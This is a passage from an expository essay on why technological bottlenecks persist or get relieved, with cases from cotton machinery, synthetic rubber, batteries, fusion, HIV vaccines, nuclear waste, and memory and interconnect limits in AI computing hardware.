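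The recovery came before gin patents peaked. Hanlon replied that inventors had already patented many improvements to carding machines and openers, and that merchants, who could store cotton for up to a year, would have expected more to follow. He also acknowledged that machine makers may have improved their designs simply by building more equipment for Indian cotton.

### Suppliers that improve at different speeds

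In cotton, the mills held back by the bottleneck were also the buyers of new machines. This link is weaker when a lagging industry sells to many others. Acemoglu and colleagues studied such cases across 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. They measured each industry's total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined quantity of labour, capital, energy and materials. They tested whether an industry's productivity grew more slowly when its suppliers' productivity grew unevenly, controlling for the suppliers' average growth.

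In the main estimate, each unit of variance in suppliers' productivity growth lowers an industry's growth by 0.744 units, with a standard error of 0.121. Suppose an industry buys equally from two suppliers. If both become 10 per cent more productive over five years, the variance is zero. If one improves by 20 per cent and the other not at all, the average is the same but the variance is 0.01. By this estimate, the industry's own growth over the five years is about 0.7 percentage points lower in the second case.

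In the CES formula, uneven percentage growth among parts that start in balance does this kind of harm only if σ is below 1. The estimate therefore suggests that suppliers' advances are poor substitutes for one another.

The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries rose from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006, whereas one would expect it to fall if improvements were quickly drawn to lagging suppliers. Computers and semiconductors pulled ahead, while pharmaceutical preparations, printed circuit assembly and turbine generators were among those that lagged. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if productivity growth had been as even across suppliers as it was in 1977–87.

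High variance could also mean that last period's laggards were catching up, which would reduce an imbalance. Allowing for this hardly changed the estimate. The result also held when the economists left out computers and electronics, although the estimate became much less precise. It held again when they used productivity changes in France, Germany and Britain to isolate developments common to several countries. Future unevenness among suppliers did not predict slower growth in the present, which it might have done if some other trend were responsible.

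Patenting also grew more slowly in technical fields that drew on others whose patenting had grown unevenly. The same relationship held among firms, which makes it less likely that errors in measuring productivity produced the main result.

Even so, *Bottlenecks* calls the size of the effect "suggestive but far from definitive". *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, a published response, objects that the paper does not address the timing of American productivity growth, which slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The response links this omission to the productivity data the paper used. The acceleration of the 1990s is especially hard to explain by a long rise in unevenness.

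The study does not show that inventors ignored the lagging industries, since they may have worked hard and failed or found the work too expensive. In the model, though, suppliers have a reason for neglect, because they earn nothing extra when their progress helps customers innovate. Ethiraj's component makers could avoid this problem by working on another firm's part. But surgical instrument makers, whose industry is among those most held back by uneven progress among suppliers, may buy from too many industries to do the same.

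Governments have sometimes supplied the missing effort. In the 1970s radio navigation was inaccurate or limited to certain areas. The American military developed the Global Positioning System to relieve that bottleneck for its own purposes. The government opened the system to civilians in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* reports that clean-energy laws revived carmakers' interest in electric vehicles in the 1990s, and that a later federal programme helped pay for better batteries.

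### How strong and how fast is the pull?

The cotton famine gives the clearest measure of how strongly lagging parts direct invention. A tripling of patents is a large response, but even at the height of the crisis, the three groups of machines that mattered most received only a little more than an even share of patents, which for three groups out of 22 is about 14 per cent. Lagging parts can therefore change what many inventors do while most continue with other work.

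The response was fast where inventors could modify a familiar machine. Patents for carding machines rose first, within about a year of the war's start. Patents for gins did not peak until 1863–64, because British firms had little experience with gins and often had to design a new machine. Hanlon mentions other gin inventors who took one to three years to respond to a change in the market. These figures measure how soon people applied for patents, and the benefits could take longer, as the fall in waste did.

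A lagging part attracts less inventive effort when nobody expects to gain from improving it. Paper mills lost interest in speed when they could not sell more paper, and game developers had little reason to demand the newest processor while most of their customers owned an older one. It also matters how long people expect a shortage to last. By 1862 some people in the cotton trade thought that American supplies might never fully recover, especially if slavery ended, which made it worth designing machines for Indian cotton. There would have been much less reason to design them if everybody had expected the shortage to end within months.

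## Why some bottlenecks outlast decades of concentrated effort

British engineers adapted their machines to Indian cotton within a few years. But Edison started work on a better car battery around 1900, and electric cars became a mass product only this century. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still haven't supplied electricity from it. People recognised the battery and fusion problems early and could see what a solution would be worth, so the delays must have other causes.

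### A fast success: synthetic rubber

Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Japan cut off 90 per cent of America's natural rubber supply, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Wilson's *The Present Status of Our Rubber Supply* put peacetime use at about 600,000 tons a year, 72 per cent of it for tyres and inner tubes. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that the government took control of around 51 plants and aimed to make 845,000 long tons of synthetic rubber a year. The main product was GR-S, equivalent to the German rubber Buna-S. The output figures below come from PSLC, a teaching site on polymers.

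| Year | GR-S output (tons) | As a share of peacetime rubber use |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | 0.6% |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 30% |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 112% |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 126% |

Output rose 180-fold in two years because chemists had already done the inventing. Germany was making Buna-S before the war, and by August 1940 American companies had preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year. The United States lacked factories. Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the Senate, found that in 1939 American officials had apparently given no thought to producing an adequate substitute at home. At Institute, West Virginia, work on the first unit for making butadiene, the main ingredient, began in April 1942, and the unit was running by January 1943. Companies, universities and the government also shared patents. In Dahmén's terms, the bottleneck was mostly a tension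 that persists because the work takes time.

The country could also save rubber and draw on a stockpile while it waited. The Rubber Survey Committee recommended a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, nationwide petrol rationing and an average of no more than 5,000 miles per car. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported the official forecast for 1943, which put essential needs at 609,000 long tons and supply at 443,000 from stock, 54,000 from imports and 254,000 from synthetic production. The stockpile was therefore almost three-fifths of that year's supply, and without it even this very fast programme would have come too late.

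### Car batteries

Edison set out to replace the lead-acid battery when electric cars were common in American cities. He had to withdraw his first nickel-iron battery because the cells leaked, and he did not sell a good version until 1909. It was durable but expensive, and it worked poorly in cold weather. Ford had launched the Model T in 1908, and for most of the twentieth century carmakers avoided the battery problem by using petrol engines.

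Chemistry limits how much energy a battery can store, because the energy is the charge it delivers multiplied by its voltage. In a lead-acid cell, 643 grams of lead, lead dioxide and sulphuric acid deliver 53.6 ampere-hours at about 2.05 volts, which is 110 watt-hours, or roughly 170 per kilogram. Water, the casing and unused material reduce the practical figure to about 35, and no refinement of the same chemistry could raise it above 170. In an early type of lithium-ion cell, 268 grams of lithium cobalt oxide and graphite deliver 26.8 ampere-hours at about 3.7 volts, for a limit of about 370 watt-hours per kilogram.

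The table shows approximate practical figures and the weight of cells needed to store 70 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an ordinary car about 400 kilometres.

| Battery | Watt-hours per kilogram | Weight for 70 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | 35 | 2,000 kg |
| First commercial lithium-ion cells, 1991 | 80 | 875 kg |
| Good car cells, mid-2020s | 250 | 280 kg |

Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells for use in portable electronics, so buyers of camcorders and phones paid for much of the early improvement. The cost of car battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $115 in 2024, or from over $70,000 to about $8,000 for a 70-kilowatt-hour pack. By 2024, more than one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric, counting plug-in hybrids. The problem is largely solved for ordinary cars but remains open for long-haul aircraft, whose fuel holds about 12,000 watt-hours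 per kilogram.

### Controlled fusion

A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach roughly 100 to 150 million °C, according to The New Indian Express' *The race to unlock near-limitless fusion energy*. Physicists have known the conditions for a useful reactor since John Lawson set them out in 1955. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) tracks progress with the "triple product", the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat.

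| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Relative to 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.045 |
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,200 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6,000 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | about 40,000 |
| ITER | 2039 (projected) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 370,000 |

All of these except ZETA are tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers that hold the fuel in magnetic fields. From 1969 to 1995 the figure doubled about every 1.7 years, roughly the pace of Moore's Law. Then the tokamak record stood for thirty years. The next large step required a much bigger machine. ITER, the international project to build one, grew out of a Soviet-American summit in 1985 and will have taken more than half a century if it meets its current schedule.

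The triple product can mislead because physicists can trade density against the time the fuel holds its heat, but they can't trade either against temperature, which has to be about 10 to 30 keV (120 to 350 million °C). The American experiment MagLIF has exceeded TFTR's triple product, but at 2.6 keV its fuel was far too cold to break even.

The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses a small fuel capsule with lasers, was the first facility to release more fusion energy than it put into the fuel target. It produced 1.5 times the laser energy in December 2022 and 4.13 times in April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy yielded 8.6 megajoules. It achieved ignition for the eleventh time in June 2026. These ratios leave out the electricity needed to run the lasers and the rest of the building.

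No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it used, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian report of a Financial Times article. Investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, raised another $1 billion in July, according to Proctor (2026), *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company says in Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that its SPARC machine will be the next to reach net fusion energy, and Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's projected date as 2027. Another start-up, Helion, aims to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says a connection to the grid will "never" happen within five to ten years. The companies are raising money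 and Bécoulet works for a slower public project, so both have an interest in the forecasts they make. Even if SPARC succeeds, a power station would still need materials that survive for years beside the reaction and a way to make tritium.

Fusion researchers can fairly object that the effort was less concentrated than it looks. In 1976 the US energy research agency published a plan with several possible budgets, and actual spending later fell below every budget the planners thought would lead to a working reactor. More money would probably have brought larger machines sooner, but it is harder to say whether it would have produced a power station.

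### An HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities have since spent many billions of dollars trying to develop one, but no regulator has licensed an HIV vaccine.

The best result from a large trial of an HIV vaccine came from Thailand in 2009. Among some 16,000 volunteers in two groups of nearly equal size, 51 people who received the vaccine became infected, compared with 74 who received a placebo. That is 31 per cent fewer infections, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time. Researchers adapted the vaccine for South Africa and tested it on 5,400 people, but stopped giving it in 2020 because it offered no protection. A large trial of a different vaccine stopped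 in 2023 for the same reason.

Vaccine designers usually try to imitate the immunity of people who have recovered from a disease, but almost nobody clears HIV without treatment. The virus also mutates quickly and copies itself into the DNA of the cells it infects, so success with other vaccines was a poor guide to developing one for HIV. Nelson (2002) points out in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that medicine is uneven in this way. Doctors can cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, but breast and prostate cancers have resisted similar efforts.

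Drugs have partly made up for the lack of an HIV vaccine. Combinations of drugs have controlled the infection since 1996, and other drugs can prevent it. In a trial published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year, became infected. Preventive drugs protect people only while they can get them and keep taking them, so a vaccine would still be valuable.

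### Nuclear waste

In his 1985 interview with American Heritage, Hughes named the disposal of waste from nuclear power stations as a present-day reverse salient. In 1957, a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences had already recommended burying the waste deep underground. The lag also held back the wider system, as Hughes's definition requires. In 1976, California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a means of disposal.

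In 1982 Congress committed the government to begin taking spent fuel by 1998, and in 1987 it told officials to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's politicians fought the plan. The government had spent around $15 billion when the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power stations. Utilities store the fuel at their own sites in pools and casks of steel and concrete, which lets the stations keep running.

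In 2000 the Finnish municipality of Eurajoki accepted a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and the government licensed its construction in 2015. Sweden's government approved one in 2022, also with the host municipality's consent. The obstacle is probably only partly technical, since a purely technical one would be expected to have stopped these countries too. A Swedish court raised doubts in 2018 about how well the copper canisters would resist corrosion, and no one can test them over 100,000 years.

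### Knowledge and cheap tests

Nelson accepts that money and demand matter. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases, for example, because the people who have them are poor. But he thinks heavy spending on improving practice is a poor investment where understanding is weak. He and Edward Wolff found that industries advance faster when they draw on stronger sciences. A strong science helps inventors identify promising paths and lets them test ideas cheaply with wind tunnels, pilot plants and computer models, without building full-scale versions.

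Nelson recognises that this explanation leaves open why some sciences are stronger than others. His tentative answer is that an applied science grows strong when people can experiment on the technology itself and get quick, clear results. He contrasts medicine with teaching. Sailors could prevent scurvy with lime juice long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is a definite substance and anybody can repeat the treatment. A teaching method that works in one school often fails in another, nobody can specify exactly what the first school did, and the lasting effects may take years to appear. The two HIV trials show that medicine can have the same problem, since the Thai result did not carry over to South Africa.

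Nelson's argument could be circular if "strong science" just means science that has led to progress. A test's length and cost can be measured beforehand, so they are a better basis for prediction.

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz turned these ideas into three rules for judging when a technology can fix a social problem. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

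- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge the results by clear criteria that few dispute.
- Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson use vaccines as their main example of success and contrast them with the teaching of reading. HIV shows that the third rule must be applied carefully, because vaccination in general has had a technical core for two centuries but HIV vaccination still has none. Synthetic rubber met all three rules. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz restate the rules more formally as a way to screen technologies before choosing among them.

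*The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes a common pattern in which inventors work for decades on a barrier that everyone recognises, make false starts, and then advance quickly once they overcome it. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that sailors needed a clock that would keep time on a rolling ship. By Ayres's account, the solution was a spring-driven chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s. In such cases the length of the wait is a poor guide to how close the solution is, because the solution depends on an advance in another trade.

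### How coupling slows improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of what happens when changing one part of a design affects others. At each step, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new costs at random for that component and every other component it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of those components falls. After many attempts, t, the cost of the whole technology follows:

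Cost ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γd*)

Here γ (gamma) is the difficulty of improving a single component, and d* is the "design complexity". If changing any component always affects the same number of components, including the one changed, d* is that number. The total number of components doesn't affect α.

Bottlenecks can persist when components depend on each other, because several random changes seldom turn out well together. Suppose each component's new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (γ = 1), and every component's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If the components are independent, an attempt to improve one succeeds one time in ten. If each change affects three components, an attempt succeeds only if their new costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6, or about one in 222.

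| | Independent components (γ = 1, d* = 1) | Each change affects three components (γ = 1, d* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 1/3 |
| Fall in cost when attempts double | 50% | 21% |
| Attempts needed to cut cost to a tenth | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |

Suppose a team has made 100 attempts and can make 100 more each year. By this formula, cutting the cost to a tenth would take 9 years with independent components and about 1,000 years with the coupled design. If the team could make 100 attempts a day, the coupled design would take less than three years. Quick tests can therefore offset much of the delay that coupling causes, and progress should be slowest in fields where tests are slow and designs are tightly coupled.

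When components differ in how many others they affect, the slowest one to improve eventually sets the pace for the whole technology. In one simulated design of seven components, one component could improve only through changes that affected four components at once, while every other component had an easier route. The whole technology improved at the rate set by that component (d* = 4), with long pauses and occasional large drops in cost. A pause in such a design is therefore weak evidence that the technology has reached a physical limit.

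The model understates inventors' abilities, since real engineers do not search at random and they learn from earlier attempts. It also keeps the design fixed, whereas an engineer might redesign a product so that its parts affect one another less, which is a form of bypass. McNerney and colleagues propose ways to test the model against real products but do not carry out the tests in that paper. The model is also better suited to a product whose cost falls gradually than to a vaccine, which has to work before its price matters.

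### Conditions for fast relief

The cases and the model together suggest that engineers relieve a bottleneck quickly when:

- somebody already has a method that works, even if only on a small scale or in another country
- a test is quick and cheap, and gives a clear result
- the performance people want lies well within the physical limits of the method
- engineers can improve the part without redesigning many others
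- the people whose consent or money the solution requires agree on the goal.

| Problem | Working method at the start? | Time for a realistic test | Agreement on the goal | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | Yes | Short | Strong, because of the war | Solved in about two years |
| Car batteries | No | Months, or years for wear | Strong among buyers | Bypassed by petrol, then largely solved |
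| Fusion power | No | Decades when it needs a new large machine | Broad, but funding varied | Open |
| HIV vaccine | No | Several years | Strong | Open, partly bypassed by drugs |
| Nuclear waste | Largely | Longer than anyone can wait | Weak in the United States | Open there, further advanced in Finland and Sweden |

Five chosen cases cannot show which condition matters most. Rubber met nearly all the conditions at once, so any of them could explain its speed. The nuclear case is more informative about local consent, because countries with similar technical knowledge but different levels of consent made different progress.

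The choice of cases also distorts estimates of how long bottlenecks usually last. If engineers met two new problems every year for a century, an easy one that takes 2 years to solve and a hard one that takes 50, half of all the problems would be hard. By the end, the engineers would have solved 98 easy problems and 50 hard ones, with 2 easy and 50 hard ones still open. A historian who studied the resulting inventions would wrongly conclude that only a third of problems are hard, while someone who listed the open problems would wrongly conclude that 96 per cent are.

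Histories of invention tend to cover bottlenecks that were solved, which makes bottlenecks in general look easier to solve than they are. Rosenberg partly guarded against this by limiting his claim to problems that people at the time were able to solve. A collection of famous unsolved problems has the opposite bias. A fair estimate of how long bottlenecks last would start from a list of those that engineers named in a given year, including obscure ones, and follow each until somebody relieved it, bypassed it or gave up.

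## Heat, memory and interconnect limits in computing hardware

Computer engineers have measured bottlenecks for decades and have often published forecasts of when each would start to limit performance. These forecasts avoid much of the hindsight in histories of invention, because engineers identified the lagging parts before anyone knew how to fix them. The main limits have been the heat a chip gives off, the speed at which it gets data from memory, and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

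### Heat

A transistor on a chip is a switch, and it uses a little energy each time it charges or discharges. The power a chip uses, nearly all of which becomes heat, is roughly:

P = N × a × C × V² × f + leakage

Here N is the number of transistors, a is the share that switch in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance of each transistor (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of cycles per second. Leakage is the power lost through transistors that are switched off.

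In 1974 Robert Dennard pointed out that if the voltage fell in proportion to the transistor's size, smaller transistors would be faster without making the chip hotter. The table compares one generation of "Dennard scaling", in which lengths shrink to 0.7 of what they were, with a generation in which the voltage stays fixed.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
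| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

The supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold, and that threshold has to fall with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that this relationship depends on temperature, so making transistors smaller does not improve it. In one of their examples, changing the threshold by 160 millivolts changes leakage by a factor of 100. Supply voltages had hardly fallen since the early 2000s, when chips had 130-nanometre features.

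The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two limits: the difficulty of reducing voltage below about 1 volt, and an insulating layer in the transistor that leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers reduced the leakage in 2007 by switching to insulators such as hafnium oxide. They had no comparable remedy for the voltage limit, and clock speeds stopped rising that year.

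Specialists had foreseen this. Dennard's paper mentioned the leakage problem, and he and two colleagues explained it in more detail in 1995. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post on the history, people were much less sure whether somebody would find a way round it. Designers meanwhile made the problem worse by doubling clock speeds with each generation, which was faster than the transistors alone allowed. Heat per unit area rose thirtyfold even while voltages were falling. Unlike Whittle with the jet engine, most chip designers did not prioritize power consumption until their next chip would have been too hot.

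An earlier heat problem may have encouraged manufacturers to wait. In the 1980s, when chips of the dominant type had reached more than 10 watts, manufacturers switched to CMOS, a design that used about a tenth of the power. CMOS dated from 1963, so they eased the heat problem with an existing technology, as the bicycle makers had done with the oil-tube drill.

In the mid-2000s manufacturers mainly bypassed the problem by putting several processors on a chip instead of building one faster processor. If running a processor at 80 per cent of its speed allows its voltage to fall to 80 per cent as well, its switching power falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or 51 per cent. Two such processors use about as much power as the original and do up to 60 per cent more work, provided the work can be divided between them. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, 16 processors make it only 6.4 times as fast, and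 no number of processors can make it more than 10 times as fast.

A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and interpreting instructions. Specialised chips, which do only a few kinds of calculation, can save power by avoiding most of this overhead. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that reformulating a task so that it needs less computation could cut its power by orders of magnitude. Graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many simple arithmetic units, became the best-known specialised chips for AI. More arithmetic units need more data, so GPUs brought computing closer to its next limit, the supply of data.

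### The memory wall

A processor holds little data itself and fetches the rest from separate memory chips, mostly DRAM. Latency is the delay before the first data arrives, and bandwidth is the amount that arrives each second after that. Bandwidth can be high even when latency is very long, as when a lorry delivers a load of disks.

Processors reduce the delay with a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close by. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, calculated how long this would be enough. If a fraction p of requests find their data in the cache, the average time for a request is:

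Average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

They assumed that the cache could answer 99 per cent of memory requests and that a DRAM request initially took four times as long as a cache request. They also assumed that processors would get 80 per cent faster each year and DRAM 7 per cent faster. The average request would then take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Since at least one instruction in five uses memory, a faster processor would no longer help once the average passed five cycles.

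Wulf and McKee thought their prediction was "probably wrong too", because earlier forecasts had relied on assumptions that later proved false. Theirs assumed that the cache's success rate would stay fixed, which TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* calls its main mistake. Caches grew from kilobytes to megabytes and gained extra levels, as HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) recounts. The end of rising clock speeds must also have helped, since single processors stopped improving by 80 per cent a year. But then manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and the gap between what a chip could calculate and what its memory could supply widened again.

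The warnings did attract effort. The chip designer Richard Sites wrote in 1996 that "the real design action is in the memory subsystems" (quoted in a slide presentation by Kruger, 2008). McKee (2003) listed warnings going back to 1989 and research workshops on the memory wall in 2000 and 2001. *Missing the Memory Wall* observed that processors already devoted a great deal of power and chip area to bridging the gap, and proposed avoiding it by placing simpler processors much closer to their memory.

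In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured how fast the parts of server hardware improved over 20 years. The table shows the cumulative growth from those rates.

| | Growth every two years | Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | × 3.0 | 1.3 years | × 243 | about × 60,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | × 1.6 | 2.9 years | × 10.5 | about × 100 |
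| Interconnect bandwidth | × 1.4 | 4.1 years | × 5.4 | about × 30 |

Over ten years, arithmetic speed increases 23-fold relative to memory speed and 45-fold relative to the speed of links between chips. An unchanged program that initially spent equal time calculating and fetching data from memory would end up spending 23 times as long fetching as calculating.

The size of the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth depends on the number format used. Gholami and colleagues credit a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) used only 64-bit arithmetic and found that NVIDIA's computing speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while its memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. By that measure, the gap widened by a factor of less than 5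 in ten years.

### One step of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it uses its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and runs on one of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA lists the GPU's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes a second and its computing speed as 17,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

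- Reading the parameters takes 100 billion bytes ÷ 19.2 trillion bytes a second, or 5.2 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That is 200 billion operations, which need 0.011 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units are therefore busy about 0.2 per cent of the time. Doubling their speed would save about 6 microseconds per token, while doubling the memory bandwidth would save 2.6 milliseconds.

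Gholami and colleagues showed the effect by timing older models on an ordinary Intel processor. GPT-2, which generates text token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole passage at once, although the two are similar in size and need about as much arithmetic.

A company that runs a model can serve many customers at once, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. In the example, arithmetic would take as long as reading memory at about 460 customers. But memory must also hold the key-value cache, which stores data for every token in each customer's conversation. The GPU has 288 gigabytes, so 188 remain after the parameters. At 516 kilobytes per token, which is what Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 52 gigabytes, and only three would fit. *A3C3* (2026) likewise describes generation as limited mainly by memory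 bandwidth, with the arithmetic units badly underused.

Training differs from generating an answer because the model processes all the tokens of a text together, so each parameter is used many times for each time it is read from memory. The same is true when the model processes a customer's question before it starts to answer. Both tasks can keep the arithmetic units busy, so which part lags depends on what the chip is used for.

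### Why many chips wait for one another

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers spread them over many. The chips must exchange results at almost every stage, and those that finish early wait for data from the others. Each Rubin GPU can read its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, but it exchanges data with other GPUs in its rack at 3 terabytes a second and over the wider network at 0.45. According to *AI+HW 2035* (2026), the speed of these links and the work of coordination become the dominant factors as models spread over more chips.

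*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how network links limit the speed of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that it sends each token to only a few of its many specialised sections, or experts. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, so data about the token has to travel there and back. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends data about each token to nine experts over links of 50 gigabytes a second, one exchange takes about 121 microseconds. Each of the model's 61 layers needs time for two such exchanges, so a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, a limit of 67 tokens a second. With links of 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and leave out other delays, but they show that faster arithmetic would do little to speed up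 the model.

Electrical signals at these speeds weaken within a few metres of copper cable, whereas light in a glass fibre can cross a data centre with little loss. Most optical links convert the signal in a separate module at the edge of the equipment, so it first has to cross a circuit board as electricity. Co-packaged optics puts the converter beside the chip, which saves power and lets more data through. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to cover a metre of fibre, much the same as a signal in copper, so co-packaged optics improves bandwidth and range more than latency. Ma and Patterson think latency now matters more than bandwidth for generating text, because the messages are small and frequent, and they recommend networks in which data passes through fewer switches.

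### Relief and bypass

The most direct way to increase memory bandwidth is to stack memory chips beside the processor and connect them with many short wires. Ma and Patterson record that a stack of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplied 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026. That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 years, or about 1.5 times every two years, which only roughly maintained the old rate of improvement. The newest version, HBM4, gets its increase by doubling the number of connections.

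HBM is also an expensive way to relieve the memory bottleneck. Its price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make, whereas the price of ordinary DRAM bandwidth fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid DRAM by filling their chips with a faster kind of memory. Language models soon became too large for this memory, and both companies later had to add DRAM. NVIDIA now sells Groq chips as a companion to Rubin.

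Software offers cheaper ways around the memory limit. One is to store each number in fewer bits. An 8-bit number takes half as much memory and half as much time to transfer as a 16-bit one, and chips can also process it faster. Another is to recalculate values instead of storing them, since arithmetic is plentiful and memory is scarce. Gholami and colleagues report that one such method cuts the memory needed for part of training by up to a factor of five but requires 20 per cent more arithmetic.

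DeepSeek made its largest savings in the key-value cache. V3 compresses each token's notes to 70 kilobytes, so the memory that held three of the long conversations in the example would hold 26. Sebastian Raschka explains that the later V4 also combines the notes for groups of older tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10 per cent of the cache memory of its predecessor V3.2. At the growth rate Gholami and colleagues found, memory bandwidth takes about ten years to improve tenfold. But the saving applies only to the cache, and the model still has to read its parameters.

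V3 can also predict a second token while it produces the first. Zhao and colleagues report that the prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time and that the method makes generation 1.8 times as fast, because the model reads its parameters once for nearly two tokens.

Computing racks face the same problem Edison did: delivering power at low voltage takes a large current and therefore a lot of copper. A rack that draws one megawatt at 54 volts, the usual voltage in such equipment, needs 18,500 amperes. NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it would move to 800 volts of direct current from 2027, which cuts the current to 1,250 amperes. By the copper formula for Edison's mains, delivering the same power with the same percentage loss would then take about 1/220 as much copper. Electronic converters can now lower a direct-current voltage cheaply, which Edison's engineers could not do. Cooling has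 changed as well, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* reports that water at 45 °C cools the whole computing tray.

| Response | Limit | Relief or bypass | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several processors per chip | Heat | Bypass | Up to 60% more work for the same power in the example |
| Stacked memory | Memory bandwidth | Relief | 16 times per stack, 2013–2026 |
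| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Memory and links | Bypass | Half the data |
| Compressed key-value cache | Memory | Bypass | V4 uses 10% of V3.2's cache at a million tokens |
| Co-packaged optics | Links between racks | Relief | Switch of 102.4 terabits a second in the Rubin platform |
| 800-volt power | Copper in the rack | Bypass | Current falls to about a fifteenth |

### DeepSeek and the American export rules

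With Rosenberg's blockades, the effect of a shortage is hard to separate from that of a higher price. The American export rules of October 2022 allow a somewhat better test, because they singled out link speed, which has no separate price. They restricted powerful chips with fast links, so NVIDIA made a version for China, the H800, that was much like its H100 but exchanged data with other GPUs in the same machine at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and published how it had coped with the slower links.

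Engineers often use "tensor parallelism", which splits each large multiplication among several GPUs and makes them exchange results at every layer. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek avoided it in training because the H800's slower links made it inefficient. Each machine also had eight network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

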